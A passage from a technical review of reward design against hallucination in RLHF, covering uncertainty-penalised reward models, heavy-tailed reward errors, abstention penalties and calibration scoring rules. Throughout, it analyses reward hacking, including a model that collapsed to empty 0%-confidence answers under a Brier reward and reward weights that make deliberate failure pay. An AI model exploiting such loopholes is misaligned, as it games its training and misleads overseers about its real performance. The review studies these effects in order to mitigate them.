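where H adds up the squared differences between the two answers in every training comparison, plus a constant. Suppose z is a single number, the constant is 1, and the answers in each comparison differed by 1. After 99 comparisons H is 100, so an answer with z = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.1. With no such comparisons H is 1, and the standard deviation is also 1. The spread therefore measures how little the comparisons have tested the features on which the score depends.

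*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM; Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) learns the spread directly from the comparisons. The reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. To predict a rater's choice, PURM averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the possible differences between the two scores. A gap of 2 between the means normally predicts that 88% of raters prefer the answer with the higher mean. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, the prediction falls to about 77%. The model can therefore fit inconsistent choices by widening the distributions.

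PURM bases its penalty on how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers, rather than on the standard deviation alone, because a spread of 10 matters little if the scores lie thousands of points apart. This overlap, measured by the average Bhattacharyya coefficient, was 48–110% higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat data. In PPO training, subtracting a multiple of it from the reward delayed reward hacking from about 1,500 steps to about 3,000. A second reward model, trained on the other half of the comparisons, served as the measure of true quality, so errors common to both halves would have gone unnoticed.

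Overlap also has a weakness as a warning sign. If the reward distributions of two answers both have a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient is 1 when their means are equal and 0.14 when the means are 4 points apart. An invented answer can therefore count as certain because it scores far above all the others.

*RewardUQ* found no method that was best across all datasets and model sizes. Starting from a network already trained as a reward model often mattered more than the choice of method. The paper's ranking favours confident correct predictions and penalises "confident false" ones, where the model prefers the wrong answer and the two answers' score ranges do not overlap. Gains on this ranking shrank as models grew larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

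### A pessimistic reward

Once the reward is a distribution, the training algorithm still needs a single number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one by imagining an adversary who may replace the reward model's distribution p with a worse one, Q. The adversary wants a low average reward but pays a cost for moving away from p, measured by KL divergence:

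pessimistic reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q‖p) }

To find the minimum, define Q\* as the distribution proportional to p(r) × exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. For any Q, the expression in braces then equals

β × KL(Q‖Q\*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Only the first term depends on Q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero when Q = Q\*, so

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

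For a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

With β = 0.5 the penalty equals the variance. Take a plain answer with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a richly detailed one with a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0:

| Answer | Mean | Variance | Pessimistic reward |
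|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Richly detailed | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The pessimistic reward reverses the ranking and puts the plain answer above the detailed one. If β is also the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, the optimal policy under the mean rewards would multiply the detailed answer's odds relative to the plain one by exp(0.3/0.5), or about 1.8. Under the pessimistic reward, it would divide those odds by exp(0.66/0.5), or about 3.7.

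Pessimism is a choice here and does not follow from probability theory alone. A standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem gives +β log E[exp(r/β)], which for a Gaussian is the mean *plus* σ²/(2β) (Hahami et al.). The detailed answer would then score 2.3 and the plain one 1.04. The argument for the minus sign is that training pushes the policy toward answers whose reward is overestimated, so an uncertain high score is more likely to be an error than an ordinary uncertain estimate.

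The formula also links three existing rules for combining an ensemble. With a very large β it returns the average score, and as β approaches zero it returns the lowest. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average matches the Gaussian case. The Gaussian version can go badly wrong when β is small. If eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and two give it −1, the average is 1.4:

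| β | Exact formula | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.60 |

In the last row, the Gaussian version gives a reward far below the score from even the harshest of the ten models.

Hahami and colleagues present σ²/(2β) as a default that needs no extra tuning, since β is already the coefficient of the KL penalty, but that convenience is doubtful in practice. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 25 times the variance, so the plain answer above would lose 1 point and the detailed one would lose 25. They accept that the two coefficients can differ, but a developer who sets them separately has an extra setting to tune. The variance estimate is also rough, with a typical relative error of about 71% when five reward models are used. The work is purely theoretical, so it does not show whether the formula beats a hand-tuned penalty.

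Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and give answers whose reward is uncertain less influence on training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise answer scores 8, but a bloated one full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the average of its group of four to 9. GRPO then gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bloated one +1.66.

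Their reward model, UARM, predicts a range for each score and adjusts the ranges on held-out data until they contain about 90% of the true ratings. It then multiplies each advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this answer)

where the noise variance comes from the width of the range and the signal variance is the group's variance minus the average noise. If the two are equal, the advantage halves. This would suppress the bloated answer's advantage, but the formula still measures every answer against the unweighted average of 9, so the concise answer would remain below average and training would still discourage it.

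Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments only test the reward model offline. Its predictions were more accurate than those of rival methods on the half of the test answers that it rated most certain. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable once the policy produces answers unlike the held-out data, which is when they would matter most for training.

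### Heavy tails and bounded rewards

The Gaussian formula describes uncertainty about one answer, but whether the KL penalty offers any protection depends on how often extreme errors occur across all the answers a policy could write. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true quality plus an error. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, without being any better than that model.

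When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by very rarely giving a hugely overrated answer. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Giving answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises the average reward by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Giving answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 cases also raises it by at least 10 points, but at a divergence of about 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 50.

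The result reverses if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Weakening the KL penalty then makes true quality rise without limit, provided true quality has no upper limit. Invented claims probably violate independence. A rater who can't check a detail overrates it precisely when it is false, so the error is largest where true quality is low. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that independence holds in practice.

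Tests for heavy tails in two open reward models mostly found none. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found a text so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny share of possible texts, but the results suggest that ordinary reward hacking comes from moderate errors that depend on the content of the answer.

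A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case because no single answer can receive an enormous score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such a reward, Preference As Reward, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would prefer the new answer to a reference answer to the same prompt. A lead of 1 point over the reference answer gives a reward of 0.73, a lead of 3 gives 0.95, and a lead of 10 gives almost 1, so the policy gains little from pushing an already high score higher.

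With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, standard PPO kept raising the reward while its answers won fewer comparisons. Preference As Reward had the highest win rate at the end of training and beat the alternatives by at least 5 percentage points on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average also bounds them, but it failed, perhaps because the ceiling rises with the average. Fu and colleagues expect reward hacking to appear in any sufficiently long run, and present their method as a way to lengthen the period in which developers can safely stop training.

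More importantly for hallucination, this function never changes the order of two answers. In the first section's example, with "I don't know" as the reference, the invented answer would get a reward of 0.73 and the abstention 0.5, so the policy would still learn to invent answers. A ceiling also limits how strongly the reward can distinguish a minor error from a dangerous one. Kwa and colleagues similarly argue that a stock-trading system would learn to ignore huge losses if its rewards were clipped.

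### Falsehoods that score with confidence

The spread reflects how much an answer differs from the reward model's training comparisons, and a false claim can closely resemble them in form. Suppose an invented birthday in a standard biography has a mean score of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 0.5, its pessimistic reward is 1.29, higher than that of the plain answer above. A true but obscure fact with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.0 would get only 0.3. Even "I don't know" could lose points if the comparisons contained few abstentions.

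Adding more reward models does not solve this if they all make the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging n reward models shrinks the loss from independent errors in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the policy converges to the optimal policy for the biased reward. Raters who consistently prefer confidently stated fabrications would create such a bias, and every model trained on their choices would learn it.

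Eisenstein and colleagues saw shared errors in practice. In a chat task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training comparisons. After RLHF against an ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were lists, because the reward models all scored lists highly. The scores in an ensemble tend to differ on borderline cases, but far from the training data the reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

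The same study comes closest to testing an ensemble against hallucination. In one task, the reward models judged whether a news summary was consistent with its source article. Ensembles improved only slightly on single models, and using members from separate pretraining runs made hardly any difference. All the reward models favoured short summaries, so the policy learned to write less and leave out numbers. This may remove some false claims, but it also removes information. The study evaluated the summaries with another automatic consistency model instead of counting false claims by hand.

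No published experiment appears to measure hallucination directly with and without a penalty for reward uncertainty. Most of the evidence is win rates, scores from other reward models and offline accuracy. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that hallucination fell from 60.6% to 27.6% on short questions, but its reward came from checking answers against retrieved documents.

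## Different rewards for a right answer, an error and "I don't know"

When training questions have known answers, the designer can assign a reward to each outcome directly, instead of inferring falsehoods from the spread of a reward model's scores. The usual choice is +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Setting λ = 0 gives the plain correctness reward.

### When answering beats abstaining

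Suppose the model's answer to a question is right with probability q. The expected reward for giving that answer is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = q(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. A model that maximises its expected reward therefore answers exactly when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for the penalty gives λ = t/(1 − t), so a designer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above 75% should deduct 3 points for an error.

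| Error penalty λ | Threshold t | Expected reward for answering at q = 0.70 | Expected reward for answering at q = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | −0.65 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2.00 | −0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues credit error penalties of this kind to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper dealt with recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule is to reject when the probability of error exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error, both measured against a correct classification. Here abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + λ points less, so the model should abstain when 1 − q is greater than 1/(1 + λ), which is the same condition as above.

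If a right answer earns R, a wrong one W and an abstention A, the confidence threshold for answering is (A − W)/(R − W). It depends only on where A lies between W and R. Some researchers give nothing for an error and t points for abstaining, and others fix the error at −1 and vary the reward for abstaining, but these schemes can set the same threshold.

The formula doesn't help with choosing λ, which should reflect how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. They note that OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and any positive λ satisfies that ranking. Exam designers have faced the same choice. Older versions of the American SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question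 with five options, which sets the threshold at 0.2, the success rate of a blind guess.

### Telling the model the penalty

Godin and colleagues proposed a three-outcome reward for question answering in 2019, according to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Their reward gave explicit credit for abstaining, and it improved precision. However, it predates today's instruction-following models, which can read the scoring rule before they answer.

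In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues proposed using that ability. They would add a sentence to each test question telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. (The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula and the later *Nature* version give 3.) If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model outscores a bold one only when the penalty is high, so no single model is best at every threshold unless it is always right. If the question states the threshold, one model can adapt and do well at every threshold.

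In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues call such questions "open rubric" and test them on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, expressed as a reward for abstaining. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. With an error penalty of 1, telling the models the rule raised the average score per question from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude and from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini.

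The models still guessed far too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Stated penalties had even less effect on maths, medical and science questions, where Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found in *Honesty over Accuracy* that 11 frontier models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty.

The *Nature* experiment mainly tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a fix for hallucination. The first section's example, abstaining when two answers disagree, lowered accuracy in all four models. With the rubric stated, the fix raised the score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, however, the prompt ruled out abstaining, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The result at zero therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little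 (from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-5), but not that models can now abstain without lowering their score.

### Training with a one-point penalty

Stating a rule in the prompt does not change the model's weights. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the rule into the training reward, with λ = 1, and optimises that reward with GRPO.

In the first section's group of eight answers (one right, five wrong and two abstentions), the plain correctness reward discouraged abstentions as much as errors. With λ = 1, the group's rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the normalized reward is +2.12 for the right answer, −0.71 for each wrong one and +0.71 for each abstention. Training now makes abstention more likely on this question.

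An abstention earns a positive advantage when the share of right answers among the attempts is below λ/(1 + λ). GRPO thus applies Chow's rule, using the group's success rate as its estimate of q. With λ = 1, a group discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues say that every group containing a right answer does so.

They trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. An otherwise similar run gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", so comparing against it isolates the effect of the reward. The table averages results across the four question sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

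| Model and setting | Wrong, two-outcome reward | Wrong, three-outcome reward | Right, two-outcome reward | Right, three-outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 63.3% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama, with documents | 47.7% | 18.8% | 52.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen, no documents | 70.6% | 12.9% | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| Qwen, with documents | 50.1% | 14.6% | 47.9% | 37.6% |

Wrong answers fell by 29 to 58 percentage points and right answers by 6 to 10. The paper's headline figure, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, instead compares the trained Llama with the untrained one on CRAG with documents. In that comparison, right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, but reinforcement learning with the two-outcome reward raised them to 60.3%. Compared with the two-outcome reward, the three-outcome reward lowered right answers on CRAG by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1.

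Those abstentions were fairly well placed. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the trained Llama abstained on 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the two-outcome model got nearly all of them wrong. Supervised fine-tuning did worse at choosing when to abstain. One such baseline, R-Tuning, trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it has already failed. With Qwen and no documents, it produced about as many wrong answers as TruthRL (11.3% against 12.9%) but only about half as many right ones (9.8% against 18.6%).

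Training can reduce errors without a matching rise in abstentions. CRAG includes questions that name the candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger, and these tend to prompt confident guesses. Training cut errors on them from 39.8% to 16.5%, but abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, because most of the improvement came from additional right answers.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG and concluded that 0 works best:

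| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

That conclusion depends on the "truthfulness" score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This score equals the average reward when λ = 1, so it favours the model trained on that reward. If each error instead subtracts 3 points, the model trained with +0.5 scores 3.1 and the one trained with 0 scores −1.6.

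### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each value of the penalty λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A single model that read the penalty in its prompt hardly adjusted to it. They used the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the model solved about 84% of the test puzzles and got most of the rest wrong. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, and the remaining 3% or so were errors and malformed answers. Models trained with moderate penalties abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. With λ = 20, the model abstained on everything.

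The more realistic test used the hardest two levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered right answers by one point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowered errors by another 3.5 points and right answers by about 25 points. A developer should prefer the model trained with the penalty of 10 only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

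The same numbers allow a rough check of Chow's rule. Questions that the λ = 1 model answers and the λ = 10 model leaves blank should have q between 0.50 and 0.91. The λ = 10 model's answer rate was about 28 points lower, and roughly 88% of the answers it dropped were right, which is inside that range. The CRAG figures fit less well. Between thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75, about 63% of the withheld answers were right, as the rule predicts. Between 0.25 and 0.50, only 13% were right, so the model with the lowest threshold must have answered many questions it should have left blank. Both checks compare separately trained models, which may also differ for other reasons.

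Matching the training penalty to the actual harm of errors works only approximately. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored their MATH models at five error penalties, the model trained with the matching penalty scored highest at three of them. At the other two, it scored close to the models trained with neighbouring penalties.

### Small models and small rewards

Jha and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for an error, and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion) on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

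| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The second row has no abstentions, as the rule predicts, since a blind guess among four options already succeeds 25% of the time. Granite's behaviour changed abruptly between −0.25 and 0, probably because its overall accuracy was near 50%, so a small change in the threshold affected a large share of the questions.

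Qwen's results are much less favourable than TruthRL's. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, the scheme Wei and colleagues used, the share of wrong answers barely changed from before training, and the share of right answers fell by almost 10 points. With a reward of 0.3, wrong answers fell by 17.0 points and right ones by 17.4, which is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than a right answer does good. The paper reports a fall in wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but the first figure comes from a model that had no option to abstain. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points, and many of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

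On MATH problems, where the model writes its own answer, the reward for abstaining had no effect on Granite. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems before training, and reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a response the model almost never produces. Wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, because the model got better at solving the problems.

To get Granite to start abstaining, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, they could teach the model to abstain but gave it no information about when to do so. After reinforcement learning, this version was right on 35% of problems, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 39%. Jha and colleagues present this as halving the errors for a loss of about 10 points of accuracy, which is true relative to the untrained model. Compared with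 reinforcement learning alone, however, the error rate was 8 points lower and accuracy was 31 points lower.

### Questions that don't fit three outcomes

All these rewards assume that a question has a right answer and that the user would prefer "I don't know" to a wrong one. Some questions have no right answer, such as "In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" Every year is wrong, so with any positive λ "I don't know" earns a higher reward than a specific year. But "I don't know" is still misleading, because it implies that he won a second prize. The right response is that he didn't, and a grader that recognises only a year or "I don't know" would count that as an error.

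One remedy is to treat "this question has no answer" as an answer, with its own probability of being right. If the answer key accepts it, the model should give this answer whenever that probability exceeds t, and loses λ if the question is hard but answerable. Reinforced Hesitation doesn't do this because it assumes that every question has a checkable answer. Mohamadi and colleagues point to a complementary method, Abstain-R1 (2026), which rewards the model for abstaining with a checkable explanation of what is missing when the given information cannot settle the question.

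Ambiguous questions cause a related problem. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. Neither the question nor the answer reveals the error. Asking which kind the user meant would help most, but a three-outcome reward gives that response 0 at best.

Some people need a best guess. A technician who can test each suggested cause of a fault in a minute loses little from a wrong suggestion and gains nothing from "I don't know". For that user, λ should be near 0, but a model trained with λ = 10 will withhold many answers worth trying.

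Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured how much a model withholds, using prompts alone. They offered the model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which puts the threshold for answering at 0.70. They also asked for a confidence score and set out principles of honesty in the prompt. After each abstention, they required the model to give its best guess. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, so it was still answering too freely for the stated payoffs. Their figures imply that about one in five of its withheld guesses was right, which is too low to state them as fact but useful to someone who can check them. With a simpler instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, the model withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

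A system can also pass a question on to a less cautious model when the first one abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues put each MATH problem to the λ = 10 model first, then to the models trained with λ = 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, and stopped at the first answer. This gave 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Leaving out the λ = 0 model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, hardly different from the λ = 1 model on its own. The main benefit of the sequence is that it shows which model answered, so the system can warn the user when a less cautious one did.

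Letting the model retry after it abstains also helps. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 retries raised the λ = 1 model's share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Many of its abstentions therefore depended on the reasoning it happened to sample, not on a fixed limit to what it could solve.

A hedged answer, such as "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure", falls between the categories. If the grader ignores the hedge, the model gains no reward by including it. If the grader counts a hedged answer as right when the date is right and as an abstention when it is wrong, the expected reward is q, the probability that the date is right. This is never negative, so the model can guess at every question without penalty as long as it adds a disclaimer. Counting all hedged answers as abstentions prevents this, but gives no credit for a guess that the user might have wanted.

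John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed separate rewards for hedged and unhedged answers in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. For example, suppose an unhedged answer earns 1 if right and −3 if wrong, a hedged one earns 0.5 if right and −1 if wrong, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected rewards are 4q − 3 for an unhedged answer and 1.5q − 1 for a hedged one. Abstaining is best when q is below 0.67, hedging is best between 0.67 and 0.80, and an unhedged answer is best above 0.80.

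The reward values must be chosen carefully. If a wrong hedged answer loses 2 points instead of 1, hedging is not the best choice at any q, and the model again has only two useful options, a flat assertion or "I don't know". The grader must also decide what counts as a hedge, and if all hedged answers fall into one category, "almost certainly 1912" gets the same reward as "1912, at a guess".

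## Rewarding a stated probability of being right

If the model reports its confidence in each answer as a number, c, there is no need to sort hedges into categories. "1912, 95% sure" and "1912, 20% sure" can earn different rewards, and each user can decide how much confidence to require. The reward then has to make c match q, the probability that the answer is right.

### Scoring the number

Whether an answer is right is a Bernoulli variable, which equals 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The probability q is the share of right answers among all those for which the model has equally good evidence. Because the model's information is limited, q can lie between 0 and 1, even though a particular answer, such as the year 1912, is either right or wrong. Although q is never observed in training, a proper scoring rule can use whether each answer was right to compute a reward whose average is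 highest when the stated probability c equals q.

Two such rules are in common use. The Brier score dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting.

| Rule | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | ln(c) | ln(1 − c) |
| Brier score | −(1 − c)² | −c² |

The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Its average is

−q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = −q + 2qc − c²

= −(c − q)² − q(1 − q)

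Only the first term of the last line depends on c. It is zero when c = q and negative otherwise, so the best report is q. For the log score, the average is q ln(c) + (1 − q) ln(1 − c). Its slope, q/c − (1 − q)/(1 − c), is positive when c < q and negative when c > q, so the best report is again q.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Average Brier score | Average log score |
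|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 0.30 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.90 | −0.57 | −1.64 |
| 0.99 | −0.69 | −3.23 |

Both rules favour the honest report, but they differ in how heavily they penalise extreme overconfidence. The Brier score never falls below −1, whereas the log score has no lower limit, so training with the log score requires restricting c to a range that excludes 0 and 1.

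Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were just the distance between c and the outcome, the model's average score at q = 0.3 would be −0.3 − 0.4c, so it would score best by reporting 0 instead of 0.3. PPO-C, the linear adjustment described in the section on reward models, has the same flaw.

### A perfect score for a wrong answer

Under the Brier score, a model that has probability q of being right and reports q as its confidence earns −q(1 − q) on average. This reward reaches its maximum of 0 when q is 0 or 1, and a model can always bring q down to 0 by writing nonsense. A wrong answer with 0% confidence therefore scores 0, while an honestly reported attempt averages −0.21 with a 30% chance of being right and −0.09 with a 90% chance. Training can reinforce these wrong answers even if the model produces them unintentionally.

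Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 63.0% accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs. When they trained it further on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. The model produced empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its calibration error was 0.

### Holding the answer fixed

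One remedy is to keep the scoring rule from influencing the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, then treats that answer as part of the prompt and trains only the words that state the confidence. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and PPO maximises a log score with the extremes clipped.

Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) was trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table uses the same measures as the earlier table for PPO-M and PPO-C, so a ranking score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

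| Method | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.346 | 0.59 | 63.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.53 | 57.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.54 | 52.6% |
| Probe on the activations | 0.019 | 0.82 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.86 | 63.1% |

PPO-M and PPO-C, which rely on a reward model's score for the answer, hardly improved on the untrained model. The improvement came from using an answer key, and the probe's good results suggest that the model's activations already contained the information.

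The gains partly carried over to other questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 without further training. On CommonsenseQA it didn't fall (0.282 before and 0.293 after), although ranking improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

Training did not change the model's accuracy. The model still answered about 37% of the TriviaQA questions wrongly, and training only made the probabilities it stated for those answers more suitable. The wrong answers stop being hallucinations only if the user sees the probability and takes it seriously, or if the system withholds answers with low confidence.

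A developer can also hold the answer fixed without reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes sampling several answers to each question to measure the success rate, then changing only the stated confidence in each training example. The new confidence combines the success rate with whether the answer in that example was right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues object to constructed confidence targets in general, because the model's confidence can be only as good as the estimates used to construct them. With ten samples and a true success rate of q = 0.3, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.14.

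### Adding a reward for being right

The other remedy is to train the answer and the confidence together, and pay for correctness as well. Let k be the weight on the Brier score:

reward if right = 1 − k(1 − c)²

reward if wrong = −kc²

The honest report is still best for any positive k, because the extra point for a right answer doesn't depend on c. An honest attempt now earns on average

q − kq(1 − q)

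A deliberately wrong answer with c = 0 still earns 0. With k = 1 the formula reduces to q², which is never negative and rises with q. With k = 2 it becomes q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is between 0 and 0.5, so the model earns more reward by deliberately failing questions in that range.

| q | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | Correctness + log score |
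|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The loophole is closed if, at every stated confidence c, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. When confidence is reported honestly (c = q), the average reward for attempts changes with q at a rate equal to the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, so under this condition a better answer never lowers the average reward. For the Brier version, the difference is 1 − k + 2kc. It is smallest at c = 0, where it equals 1 − k, so k must not exceed 1. With k = 2, a right answer reported at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

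The log score fails this test at any weight, because ln(c) falls without limit as c approaches 0. With a weight of 1, giving up beats an honest attempt when q is below about 0.65. A small enough weight is safe in practice if the model cannot report confidences very close to 0.

### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call the version with k = 1 RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with a variant of GRPO. For two thirds of the questions, they first removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. They trained a second model on maths problems. For comparison, they also did training runs that rewarded only correctness.

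| Test and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other question sets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other question sets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

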